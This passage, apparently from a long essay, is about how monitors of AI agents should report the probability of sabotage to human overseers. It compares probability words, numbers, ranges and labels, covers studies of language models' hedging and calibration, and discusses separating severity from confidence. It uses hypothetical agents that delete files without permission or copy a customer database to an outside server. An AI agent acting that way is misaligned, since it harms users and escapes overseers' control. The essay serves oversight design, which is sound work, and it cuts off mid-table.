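4. Put the boundary between neighbouring phrases where their curves cross, and treat phrases with practically the same curve, such as "likely" and "probably", as synonyms.
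5. Test the result on other people. Here, 27 British analysts gave their own readings of the phrases.

On average, 79% of the British analysts' readings fell inside the new ranges, compared with 53% for the US list and 56% for the British one. A quicker method uses only each person's best estimate for a phrase and draws the boundary where the distributions of estimates for neighbouring phrases cross. It reached 58%, so most of the gain depended on the full set of ratings. Only about 25 people judged each phrase, so these percentages are rough.

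For climate terms, the researchers built the lexicon from three answers per phrase (lowest, best and highest), given by more than 300 Americans.

| Phrase | Climate panel's definition | Range from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | Below 10% | 0–15% |
| Unlikely | Below 33% | 15–40% |
| Likely | Above 66% | 40–75% |
| Very likely | Above 90% | 75–100% |

Among British readers, 50% of best estimates fell inside the new ranges and 27% inside the panel's. Among Australians, the figures were 45% and 25%. These readers could consult the panel's table, which should have favoured the panel's ranges.

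Some of the improvement comes from wider bands. "Very likely" covers 25 percentage points in the new lexicon and 10 in the panel's. A band from 0% to 100% would contain every reading but give no information. In the new lexicon, a 45% chance also counts as "likely", because four phrases have to cover the whole scale.

A worse problem for monitors is that the method puts boundaries at the probabilities where readers' interpretations change, which are seldom those where the best response changes. The Canadian analysts' best-fitting probability for "remote chance" averaged 23%, far too high for a label meaning less than 0.25%. A developer should set the cut points first, then use readers' interpretations to choose the least misleading phrase for each band.

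### Why senders like words

People usually prefer to express uncertainty in words but to receive it in numbers. Dhami and Mandel review the research on this "preference paradox" in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*. Speakers find words easier and more natural. They are more inclined to use words when the uncertainty comes from their own lack of knowledge, and numbers when it comes from variation in outcomes, as with the weather. Doctors favour words less strongly when they describe a drug's more severe side effects. People given information about food safety preferred single figures to ranges.

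Some of the benefits speakers get from using words harm listeners. A forecaster who called an event "doubtful" loses more credibility when it happens than one who said there was "a small chance" of it, so forecasters can protect their credibility by choosing phrases carefully. Vague phrases also let people reinterpret a forecast once they know the outcome. A developer should want reports that are hard to reinterpret, because checking a monitor's calibration depends on being able to tell when its reports were wrong. People also find words easier to express than numbers, but software can print either just as easily.

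When a monitor's 70% rests on thin evidence, a report can give the number and include how much it might change. Lewis's argument against rounding therefore also applies to the stronger argument for words, which is that imprecise knowledge should be described in imprecise language, so "likely" may seem more honest than "70%".

Receivers may prefer numbers even when another format serves them better. Most of the loan specialists who wanted AI help chose the exact probability, although they had made better decisions with a yes/no signal at 50%. Preferences can also change with use. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit that put figures beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Analysts resisted at first because they feared readers would think the probabilities had been measured scientifically. They got used to the figures, and the unit paid more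 attention to the judgments behind them.

### Testing whether numbers create false rigour

The Canadian analysts' fear is common. Friedman and colleagues derived predictions from it for their experiments with national security professionals. If numbers make an estimate look more scientific than it is, they should make people more willing to act on it, strengthen their approval or disapproval, or make them less willing to wait for more information.

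Participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue hostages in Syria, with the chances given in either words or numbers. They then rated their support for acting and for waiting on seven-point scales. None of the predicted effects appeared. Numbers lowered support for acting by 0.45 points among 1,458 people recruited online and by 0.81 among 199 students at a military college, most of them serving officers. Among 208 officials at a second college, the drop was only 0.10 and could easily have been chance. Among the military college students, numbers also raised support for waiting by nearly one point.

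The words and the numbers may have conveyed different probabilities, which weakens the experiment as evidence that numbers make people cautious. The researchers converted each word to the middle of its official band. In one version of the rescue, it was "likely" (65%) that the hostages were in the building and "very likely" (80%) that soldiers could then bring them out alive, which gives a 52% chance of success. But people in the studies described earlier typically read those words as about 73% and 85%, which gives 62%. The researchers also converted "unlikely" harm to civilians to 35%, though most people take the word to mean about 20%. Participants who saw numbers were therefore probably judging a worse plan than those who saw words. The results also do not show which decisions were right, and it isn't obvious whether halting an agent or letting it carry on is the cautious choice for its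 overseer.

Numbers did make people less accurate when they had to produce the estimates themselves. In a second experiment, participants judged the chances that 35 statements about world affairs were true or would come true. Officials who answered in numbers had Brier scores 14% worse than those who chose from seven phrases, and the gap was 11% in the online group. The researchers scored numbers and phrases at the same level of coarseness, so the difference came from which band people chose. Officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50% in numbers and 19 in words. One explanation is that someone who wants to leave room for doubt may drop from 100% to 95% when using numbers, but from "almost certain" to "very likely" when using words, which is a much bigger step.

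Among participants who scored better than the median, the two formats did not differ significantly. Training may help the rest. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports that two minutes of training significantly improved performance in a study of 1,894 national security officials. These findings matter if overseers have to record their own estimates, but they are not a reason to hide a monitor's calibrated probability.

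### Arithmetic with words

Overseers often have to combine probabilities. Suppose a monitor reports that an agent "likely" deleted some files and that, if it did, it "likely" had no permission. If both probabilities are 70%, the chance of an unauthorised deletion is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. An overseer whose threshold for halting the agent is 39% would halt it. An overseer given only the words would naturally conclude that an unauthorised deletion is also "likely", which overstates the chance. If the overseer instead reads each "likely" as ODNI's range of 55% to 80%, the chance is between 30% and 64%. That range includes the 39% threshold, so the overseer still can't tell whether to halt the agent.

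Dhami and Mandel report experiments in which people averaged and multiplied probabilities less accurately, and more often admitted to guessing, when given words instead of single numbers. Numerical ranges are no better than words for these calculations.

Readers who are bad with numbers are also worse at using official lists of words. In the experiment with four formats, people with higher numeracy scores agreed more closely with ODNI's ranges (a correlation of 0.25). Dhami and Mandel conclude from this and similar findings that low numeracy, a common argument for using words, is a poor reason to withhold figures.

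### Ranges, single figures and mixed formats

If readers get the meaning of "likely (55–80%)" from the range, a developer might drop the word. In another of Mandel and Irwin's experiments, 1,202 people read an intelligence forecast that used NATO's terms. They understood the range alone and the word with its range significantly better than the word alone. Agreement, using the re-analysis's measure of overlap, was 40% for words, 72% for words with ranges and 75% for ranges. Adding the word to the range gave no measurable benefit.

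Ranges also cause problems, according to Dhami and Mandel. Some people treat the top of a range as the correct value, while others base their decision on the bottom. In one experiment, nearly half the participants who received a range waited for more information before deciding, even though they also had a best estimate and waiting was costly. An overseer who waited while an agent was running would give it more time to do damage.

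Adding a word to a single figure can also weaken the figure's effect. Cancer patients who read that a side effect was "common" and also saw its frequency expected more side effects than patients who saw only the frequency. When a forecast includes both, a forecaster who turns out to be wrong loses more credibility for writing "unlikely, 20%" than for writing "20%, unlikely". If a monitor's report needs both, the number should come first.

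Ho and colleagues note that people may read a single figure as "at least", "at most" or "about" that much. This ambiguity is small compared with that of "unlikely", and the developer can reduce it by writing "about 12%". When a monitor has already computed a probability, a single figure conveys it better than the other four formats.

### Colours and level names

Many monitoring tools are likely to show overseers a colour or a level, such as "high", instead of a probability word or a number. These labels are quick to scan and usually suggest an action, since most people take red to mean "stop". But they don't naturally correspond to probabilities, so without a key overseers can only rank them. Overseers can't tell from "amber" whether the chance is above or below even, as they can from "unlikely", even though people disagree about exactly what "unlikely" means.

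Level names can also convey things other than probability. The tiers that replaced the US Department of Homeland Security's colour-coded threat warnings included "elevated" and "imminent". Friedman and colleagues point out that these tiers have no clear equivalents in probability either. "Elevated" compares the threat with a normal level that the reader has to guess, and "imminent" describes timing.

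The mismatch is worst when the action threshold is low. The monitor described earlier sends actions to review when the probability of sabotage is between 0.25% and 39%. Of the 990 actions in that category, about 28 were sabotage. If the report colours them amber, an overseer may think sabotage is a serious possibility in each case, although about 97 in 100 are harmless.

Naming the categories after the responses ("log", "review" and "halt") avoids the problem, because "review" doesn't imply how probable sabotage is. The probability can go in front, as in "4%: review". Neither the loan specialists nor the fact-checkers saw a recommendation and an exact probability together, so those experiments don't show whether the number would weaken the recommendation.

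## When the AI chooses the words itself

A monitor that is a language model doesn't need software to pick its labels. It can write its own verdict, such as "the agent probably had permission to delete these files". How much an overseer can learn from the "probably" depends on three things that researchers measure separately:

- the probability the model gives when someone asks what "probably" means
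- how confident the model is in the claims it marks with "probably"
- how often those claims are true

The probability a model says a word stands for can differ from how consistently it repeats the claims it attaches that word to, and from how often those claims are true. A model could define "probably" as 70% but use it for claims that it contradicts half the time when asked again, and only a third of those claims might be true.

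### How models define the words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from small open ones such as Mistral 7B to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and each answered ten times per expression. They put the expressions in the same order as the people in Mosteller and Youtz's review, and nearly all of them agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They disagreed most about "possible", as people do, and gave it an average of about 51%, compared with 37% for people.

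Models also assign somewhat higher probabilities to most of the other words than people do. People's averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 and the models' to about 96, so the models average roughly 5 points higher per word. Petridis and colleagues warn that a person will therefore underestimate the probability behind a model's "unlikely". They are right in principle, but 5 points is small compared with the disagreement among people, whose readings of "unlikely" mostly range from 5% to 30%. Some of the gap may also exist because the human figures date from 1990 or earlier.

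When the researchers asked for an explanation with each number, most models' answers became more consistent but no closer to people's. A few models lost track of the task. In several trials, GPT-OSS-20B explained "almost certain" by working out how often anyone would type that exact prompt, and in one of those trials it answered 1%.

In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases* (2024), Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 23 phrases in investment and medical advice. GPT-4 differed from people no more than people differed from one another. So a good model is about as reliable as a human colleague, at least in what it takes the phrases to mean.

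### When the model disagrees with the speaker

Models interpret words such as "likely" less consistently when the words describe something the models have information about. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed people and models sentences such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked how probable Maria thought it was. Nobody could know whether the boss had two pets, so the uncertainty word was the only basis for an answer. On these sentences, seven of the ten models matched the usual human answers better than the average person did.

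The researchers then used statements that were plainly true or false, such as a sentence naming the capital of Peru. The truth of the statement should make no difference, because the question is still what the speaker believes. But the six best models gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the gap was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect. In a follow-up with 400 science statements, nine of the ten models had gaps between 6 and 17 points.

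The same thing happens when models write. Belem and colleagues gave ChatGPT two passages in which scientists called a finding "probable" and asked for a headline for each. The headline began "Scientists Conclude" when the finding was that humans are the main cause of climate change, but mentioned a "Possible Link" when it was the false claim that early vaccination raises the risk of autism. Neither headline reports the confidence the scientists expressed, though an editor might well approve of the second.

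An overseer can run into this problem wherever one model summarises another's verdict. If a monitor writes "probable sabotage" but the summarising model finds sabotage implausible, the summarising model may write "possible sabotage" instead. The models in the experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Putting a number in the sentence may not solve the problem. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) added expressions of doubt to factual statements and measured how well the models' confidence then matched their accuracy. Adding "possibly" helped more consistently than adding phrases such as "I'm 0% confident", perhaps because such phrases are rarer in training text. It is safer to keep the monitor's number in a separate field and have software copy it into the summary unchanged.

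### From a number to a word and back

A monitor that writes its own labels has to turn a probability into a word. Petridis and colleagues tested this with a round trip. They gave a model a number, such as 30, and asked for a word or short phrase to describe it. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the distance between the two numbers. Each model made 150 round trips.

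A model that returned 50 for every number would be off by 25 points on average. Even a perfectly consistent model will make some errors if it has only a few phrases. Suppose it divides the scale into k equal bands and always returns the middle of the band. Each band is 100/k points wide, and a number is on average a quarter of that width from the middle, so the average error is 25/k. Dividing 25 by each model's average error therefore gives the number of equal bands that would produce the same error.

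| Model | Average error, in points | Equal bands with the same error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.0 | 2.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20.7 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | Fewer than 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 | Fewer than 1 |

A fixed list of seven equal bands would give a reader who knew the list an error of about 3.6 points, lower than that of any of the 19 models. ODNI's seven uneven bands would give an error of about 4.6 points, roughly the same as the best model's. Each model was also decoding its own phrases, an advantage that overseers lack.

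Small models did much worse than large ones from the same family, and four of the 19 did worse than always answering 50. This is a problem for developers who use small models as monitors to save money. Some models also chose phrases inconsistently. Given the same number five times, GPT-5.4 nearly always returned the same phrase, while Gemma 4 8B returned about three different ones.

The test provides little information about the probabilities that matter most for a monitor, because the researchers drew their numbers evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose a model describes both 0.1% and 4% as "very unlikely" and turns that phrase back into 3%. Its errors of 2.9 points and 1 point would be excellent scores. But with a review threshold of 0.25%, the model has given the same label to an action the overseer should log and one the overseer should review.

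### What a model's words mean when it writes them

Overseers could learn what a model means by "perhaps" if it uses the word consistently, even though it might use it quite differently from people. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency by having 13 models answer questions from 11 datasets, using at most one expression of uncertainty per sentence.

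To measure a model's confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers did not contradict the sentence. The meaning of an expression is the model's average confidence in the sentences that contain it. Suppose a model writes "probably" in three sentences, and 9, 7 and 5 out of ten further answers are consistent with them. Its "probably" then means 70%. (As with other repeated runs, this measures consistency, not accuracy.)

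Within one dataset, an expression's average confidence predicted the model's confidence in new sentences fairly well, with an error of 8 to 16 points depending on the model. When the researchers applied these averages to a different dataset, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5, it rose from 11 to 26. An overseer who has learned how confident GPT-5 is when it writes "probably" on one kind of task could therefore badly misjudge its confidence on another.

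One reason is that the meaning of an expression changes with the difficulty of the task. For several models, the confidence behind an expression was clearly higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" may therefore indicate more confidence when a monitor reviews file deletions than when it reviews ignored instructions, which were harder for most of the monitors in Apollo Research's study to rate.

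Different expressions also meant nearly the same thing. In Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers, the standard deviation of the meanings was only 8% of their average. If the average were 80%, most expressions would lie within about 6 points of it. Larger models used expressions more consistently than smaller ones, but the meanings of their expressions differed less. Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt that tells models they have good insight into their own uncertainty. This prompt is known to bring models' hedging closer to human usage, but it made the meanings more alike in all four models tested.

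Most models' expressions kept a similar order from one dataset to the next, but much of that consistency came from counting sentences with no hedge as a separate expression. Without those sentences, the correlation between the orders fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B. Qwen3 1.7B, one of the smallest models, was unaffected. For many models, then, whether the model hedged at all is more informative than which hedge it chose.

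A missing hedge is weak evidence that a claim is sound. According to *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), it is well established that language models make flat assertions when the evidence calls for a hedge or no answer at all.

### Learning a model's dictionary from its mistakes

If a model's words don't carry their usual meanings, a developer can use its past answers to estimate how likely an answer is to be right when the model uses each word. Duan and colleagues first tried interpreting models' hedges using the average human meanings from their table of 115 expressions. This worked better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where the AUROC was 41%. Guessing gives 50%, so GPT-4o tended to use more confident words for its wrong answers than for its right ones.

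Their alternative, VOCAL, learns the numbers from the model's own record. It collects answers that contain expressions of uncertainty, marks each answer right or wrong, and looks for the set of values that gives the smallest logarithmic penalty. Suppose a model has used "likely" in 20 answers, of which 9 were right. If "likely" has the value c, the total penalty is

−9 × ln(c) − 11 × ln(1 − c)

At 65%, which is about what people mean by "likely", the penalty is 15.4. At 30% it is 14.8. The lowest penalty is 13.8, at 45%, which is the share of "likely" answers that were right (9 of 20).

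The fit is more complicated when an answer contains several expressions, because VOCAL averages their values. Suppose the model has also given ten answers that contain both "likely" and "I think", and seven were right. Suppose too that it never uses "I think" by itself. The average of the two values should then be 70%. Since "likely" already has a value of 45%, "I think" gets 95%, although only 70% of the answers containing it were right. Together the two values predict accuracy well, but the value for "I think" would mislead anyone who read it on its own.

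Rare expressions need further treatment, because the fit can overreact to a few chance results, as isotonic regression does. VOCAL therefore adds a penalty for giving similar expressions very different values:

γ × W × (difference between the two values)²

Here W is the similarity of the two expressions and γ sets how strongly the rule applies. Duan and colleagues measure similarity crudely, by how many three-letter sequences two expressions share. "Likely" shares four with "unlikely" and none with "probable", so the rule pulls "likely" towards its opposite rather than its synonym. They set γ low, at 0.005, so the pull probably matters only for expressions with few examples.

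These are some of the values they report for GPT-4o on a set of science questions:

| Expression | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sure | 83% | 84% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

The figures listed for GPT-4o are probably positions in a ranking, since they are all multiples of 1/31, which an ordinary fit would not produce. The last row would then mean that "likely" ranked last, not that GPT-4o was never right when it wrote the word, as a literal reading would suggest. Even so, GPT-4o's "likely" and "very likely" were warning signs, and a person would have taken them as reassurance.

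VOCAL raised GPT-4o's AUROC on the mathematics problems from 41% to about 60%. In five of six comparisons, it also beat two other methods that need only one answer from the model. Its raw values were not well calibrated. The average error for GPT-4o across three datasets was 13 points, but isotonic regression reduced this to under 3. When the researchers applied one model's dictionary to another model's answers on the science questions, the AUROC was between 60% and 72%, so models share some but not all habits.

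VOCAL is in effect the recalibration described earlier, applied to words instead of scores. It also needs labelled cases, and Liu and Cohan's results suggest that a developer would have to repeat it when the work changes. Once the developer has the dictionary, there is little reason to show the overseer the model's "likely", because the software can look up the number and show that instead.

### Words as a source of numbers

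The best evidence in favour of model-written hedges comes from Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*. They gave 80 models a difficult multiple-choice exam and measured each model's uncertainty in three ways: a number the model stated, its token probabilities, and a separate model's score of how uncertain the answer's wording sounded. The wording scores were better calibrated than the other two measures and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

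This result is less favourable to hedges than it looks. The separate model may have been reacting to more than the hedging. Small models often ignored the instructions or left out any sign of uncertainty, and the separate model tended to rate those answers as highly uncertain. Many of them were wrong, so the scores looked informative for a reason unrelated to hedging. The token probabilities were also averaged over the whole response, which is a weaker measure than the probability of the verdict itself. And because a model read the answers, the study doesn't show that a person would get the same information from them.

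Still, a monitor's wording may contain information that its stated number lacks, especially since stated numbers cluster on a few values. To use that information, a developer can have a second model score the text, recalibrate the score against labelled cases, and show the overseer only the resulting probability. Tao and colleagues therefore give developers a reason to collect hedges, but not necessarily to show them to overseers.

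### How people respond to hedged answers

People can't see a model's internal confidence, so they judge an answer by how it reads. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their experiments, 301 Americans read questions and a model's explanations of its answers, then estimated the probability that each answer was right. The models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 75% to 78%. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates reached only 59% or 60%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also greatly overestimated how often the models were right.

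In a second experiment, the researchers prompted the models to begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants gave the lowest probabilities when the model said "I am not sure" and the highest when it said "I am sure". They were also more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only the answer and the hedge. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be chance.

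A monitor's long explanation may therefore cancel out its hedge. If the monitor also writes more about some kinds of case than others, overseers will trust it more on those cases for no good reason. A developer can limit the effect by capping explanation length and putting the probability first.

The experiment also shows how readily a model will invent reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and the answer, velocity, was correct. Told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts "may not necessarily have the same direction", which is impossible if they are stuck together. The instruction produced this objection, and an overseer could have spent time checking a problem that didn't exist.

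The phrasing of a hedge also matters. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier finding that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced people's reliance on a model's wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. The paper's own experiment tested where in an answer to show the uncertainty. In it, 192 people saw eight hard medical questions, with answers from a model that was right on four of them. One group saw no uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or shading on individual words.

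| Where the uncertainty appeared | Effect compared with showing none |
|---|---|
| Whole answer | People were less confident in their own answers |
| Each reasoning step | People were less confident and did less checking of outside sources |
| Individual words | People agreed with the model more often |

None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. The result for reasoning steps is the most worrying for oversight, because people who could see which steps were doubtful seem to have relied on the marks instead of looking things up. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different design (a bar, a diagram and a heat map), so the comparison is imperfect, but it gives reason to doubt that more detailed hedging makes overseers more careful.

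### Who should choose the label

A developer can let the monitor write its own hedges, or have it output a number that fixed code converts to a label. The code recalibrates the number, then labels the result "log" below 0.25%, "halt" above 39% and "review" in between.

The main advantage of fixed code is that it always gives the same probability the same label. If the developer replaces the monitor, the new model must be recalibrated, but the overseers don't have to learn a new vocabulary. When a monitor writes its own hedges, an update to the model could change what "probably" means without anyone noticing. Fixed labels are also easier to check. Overseers can count how many of last month's "review" cases turned out to be bad, but with free text they would first have to decide which sentences made the same claim.

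The closest thing to a test of fixed labelling is a simulation by Steyvers and colleagues. They used a rule with two cut points to pick "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" from the model's token probability. They then kept only those ratings from the second experiment where the participant had happened to see the hedge the rule would have picked. In these cases, people's confidence was much closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the comparison was with ordinary explanations, so the simulation doesn't show that code chooses hedges better than a model told to express its doubts.

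The rule did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Participants could now recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. When they rejected a model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time, while the model's would have been right 39% of the time. A warning is more useful to an overseer who can look at the agent's files or ask an engineer.

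Fixed code can't correct a wrong probability. If a monitor gives 0.1% to cases whose true probability is 5%, the code will label them all "log", and the consistent labels may make the mistake harder to spot. A model choosing its own words might have mentioned something odd.

The strongest argument for letting the monitor write is that a sentence can say what it did not check. Suppose a monitor sees an agent delete a set of files but can't open the ticket that might have authorised the deletion. It estimates a 75% chance that the ticket did so. With authorisation, the probability of sabotage would be 0.2%; without it, 47%. The overall probability is

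0.75 × 0.2% + 0.25 × 47% ≈ 12%

"12%: review" gives the overseer the right category but doesn't identify what to check. An overseer who also knows that the monitor couldn't open the ticket can read the ticket in a minute and decide what to do. The probability will then either drop to 0.2%, which calls for logging, or rise to 47%, which calls for a halt.

The useful part of that sentence is the missing check, which needs no probability word. "This is probably fine" would have been no help. So the developer can divide the work, with code supplying the number and label and the model filling in one further field:

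"12%: review. Not checked: whether the ticket authorised the deletion."

A model that has to fill in the extra field every time may invent something, as GPT-3.5 did with the carts, so "nothing" has to be an acceptable entry. Software can also compare the entry with the log of what the monitor opened, and list any files the monitor skipped without mentioning them. If another model summarises the case, software should add the number, the label and the unchecked items after the summary is finished, so that the summarising model can't reword them.

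The harder problem is that overseers may check only the listed item, much as the people who saw doubtful reasoning steps checked outside sources less. A developer could test for this by planting cases in which the listed item is harmless and the real problem is elsewhere in the transcript.

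## Reporting severity and strength of evidence separately

A report of "12%: review" gives an overseer the probability of sabotage and a recommended response, but not how much damage the sabotage would do. A note that the monitor couldn't open a ticket shows that the 12% is provisional, but not how much it might change. Many reports give only one label instead, such as "medium risk". An overseer could take that to mean that a problem is fairly likely, that it would be fairly serious, or that the evidence for it is fairly good.

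### Two cases called "medium"

Suppose a monitor labels two cases "medium". In the first, there is a 60% chance that an agent saved a file under the wrong name, a harm of 1. In the second, there is a 2% chance that an agent copied a customer database to an outside server, a harm of 500. As before, a review counts as a loss of 1 and prevents four fifths of the harm, while halting the agent counts as a loss of 40 and prevents all of it.

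| Case | Expected cost of logging | Of review | Of halting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misnamed file: 60%, harm of 1 | 0.6 | 1.12 | 40 | Logging |
| Copied database: 2%, harm of 500 | 10 | 3 | 40 | Review |

Trivial faults are usually more common than grave ones, which makes the shared label more dangerous. If there are 100 trivial cases for each grave one, the average loss per "medium" case is 0.69 for logging and 1.14 for a review. An overseer who knew only the label and these averages would do best to log everything, including the possible theft of the database.

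Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, name two mistakes that analysts make when they don't consider probability and severity separately and then together. In "consequence neglect," analysts focus on how probable events are and overlook improbable disasters. In "probability neglect," they focus on the disasters without asking how probable they are.

A separate severity rating still leaves probability and strength of evidence to confuse. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026), a framework for analysts of online influence campaigns, rates severity and confidence separately. It points out that a low-confidence signal may need urgent monitoring if the target is a critical institution, while a high-confidence finding may need little action if the harm would be slight. But its "low confidence" means both that the signals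 are weak and that there is a strong innocent explanation. Weak signals are a matter of evidence, whereas a strong innocent explanation makes the campaign improbable. (Models' severity scores, such as those in Apollo Research's study, leave out both probability and strength of evidence.)

### Likelihood and confidence in intelligence reports

ODNI's standard, described earlier, separates likelihood from confidence, which is how well founded a judgment is. CIA's *Tradecraft Review of the 2016 Intelligence Community Assessment on Russian Election Interference* (2025) quotes the definitions of two confidence levels. High confidence generally means high-quality information from multiple sources, and moderate confidence means credible and plausible information without enough corroboration.

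Analysts often state their confidence in a judgement without stating its likelihood. In 2002 they judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) note in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* that this could have meant a 90% chance, or a 60% chance on which most analysts agreed. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print* observes that a later estimate also gave no likelihood when it expressed high confidence that Iran would be unable to produce enough plutonium for a weapon before about 2015.

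The 2017 assessment of Russian interference has the same gap. The CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency (NSA) judged that Vladimir Putin had "aspired" to help Donald Trump's chances of election, the CIA and FBI with high confidence and the NSA with moderate confidence. A reader can't tell whether the NSA thought the claim less probable or the evidence weaker, although ODNI's *Background to "Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections"* (2017), published with the assessment, distinguishes likelihood from confidence.

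According to the CIA review, the NSA and a few other participants were uneasy about the small number of sources and the lack of corroboration, which concern the evidence, and about "the possibility for an alternative judgment", which bears on the probability. The review found that moderate confidence fitted the definitions better because the assessment emphasised a single secret report. That is a criticism of the evidence, and the claim could still have been very probable.

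Readers also mix up likelihood and confidence. The US National Intelligence University (NIU) wrote in a 2019 study, released in 2024, that senior officials were confused when analysts put both in the same sentence. A 2013 instruction to state them separately became part of ODNI's standard in 2015, but NIU found that the confusion persisted. One analyst quoted in the study thought the agencies were using one scale for "concepts that require at least two scales". This evidence comes from documents and complaints, not experiments, so it doesn't show how often readers make the mistake.

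People can keep the two apart when asked about each. In *Medicine in words and numbers*, participants put the probability in one medical case at about 15% and their confidence in that figure at nearly 90 out of 100.

NIU also considers it nonsensical to forecast with low confidence that one country will "almost certainly" invade another. Yet CIA director Michael Hayden told President George W. Bush something very similar in 2007 about a Syrian nuclear reactor. Friedman and Zeckhauser recount that Hayden was sure the reactor belonged to a weapons programme but offered that judgment with low confidence because he could not find the programme's other parts.

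Hayden's position was coherent, because general knowledge can make someone nearly certain without much evidence from the case itself. If 0.1% of transcripts are bad, a monitor that hasn't opened a transcript can still report a calibrated 0.1% probability that it is bad. A monitor that has read every line may report the same number, so an overseer would want to know whether a monitor has read the transcript.

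*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, marks claims without enough evidence as "unresolved" and warns that this does not mean "safe". It also shows that a tester needs 29 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is at most 10%, and 2,995 to be equally confident that it is at most 0.1%.

### The climate panel's scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also separates likelihood from confidence, but it bases confidence on two ratings. It rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Together, these determine one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

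The panel's method is clearer than that of American agencies, which have disagreed about whether confidence should also reflect the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the risk of deception. Evidence and agreement can differ in strength. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that climate scientists often base estimates on detailed simulations but reach substantially different conclusions when they use different models or data.

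A developer could report agreement between monitors in the same way, but it would be weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts because AI models make many of the same errors. Neither system indicates whether further work would change the estimate, which is often what an overseer most needs to know.

### When another check is worth making

Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree, and how much new information could change the estimate. If an overseer has to act at once and wants the lowest expected loss, none of these matters, and a 30% chance should be treated the same way however the monitor reached it. The third part matters when there is time to check something before acting.

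Suppose an overseer can only halt an agent, for a certain loss of 40, or let it continue and lose 500 if it commits sabotage. Halting has the lower expected loss when the probability of sabotage is above 8%. If a monitor assigns each of two agents a 30% probability of sabotage, then without more information the overseer should halt both.

For the first agent, the monitor has read everything available, and no further check would change the estimate. For the second, it has not read one log file, which would move the probability to either 5% or 80%. If the 30% is calibrated, the possible results must average 30%, so the chance q of moving to 80% satisfies

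80q + 5(1 − q) = 30, which gives q = 1/3.

Reading the log will therefore lower the probability to 5% two times in three, and the overseer can then let the agent continue at an expected loss of 25. Otherwise the overseer halts it at a loss of 40. The average loss is 30, compared with 40 for halting without reading the log, so the log is worth reading if doing so adds a loss of less than 10. Reading more about the first agent would waste time.

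A check is worthwhile only if its result could change the overseer's decision, however much it changes the probability. If reading the log could change the probability only to 20% or 40%, the overseer would halt the agent either way and would gain nothing by reading it. The calculation also assumes that the agent does no harm while the overseer reads. If the agent might do harm in that time, the overseer should pause it first or include the possible harm from the delay in the calculation.

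Two presidential decisions depended partly on how risky it was to wait and whether more could be learned by waiting. Michael Hayden's CIA analysts were surer about the Syrian reactor than the agency later was about Osama bin Laden's hiding place, but the reactor was years from producing weapons material and there was more to learn, so George W. Bush could wait. By spring 2011, Barack Obama's officials had run out of practical ways to learn more about bin Laden's compound, and every week raised the risk that its occupants would leave.

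Friedman and Zeckhauser studied 223 people at the US National War College to test whether officials respond to such information. Participants read about three possible operations, each described with a probability and a short statement about each part of confidence. They then rated, on a seven-point scale, how much they supported gathering more information.

| | Further study could change the estimate | Further study would not change it much |
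|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree substantially | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts disagree little | 5.19 | 4.31 |

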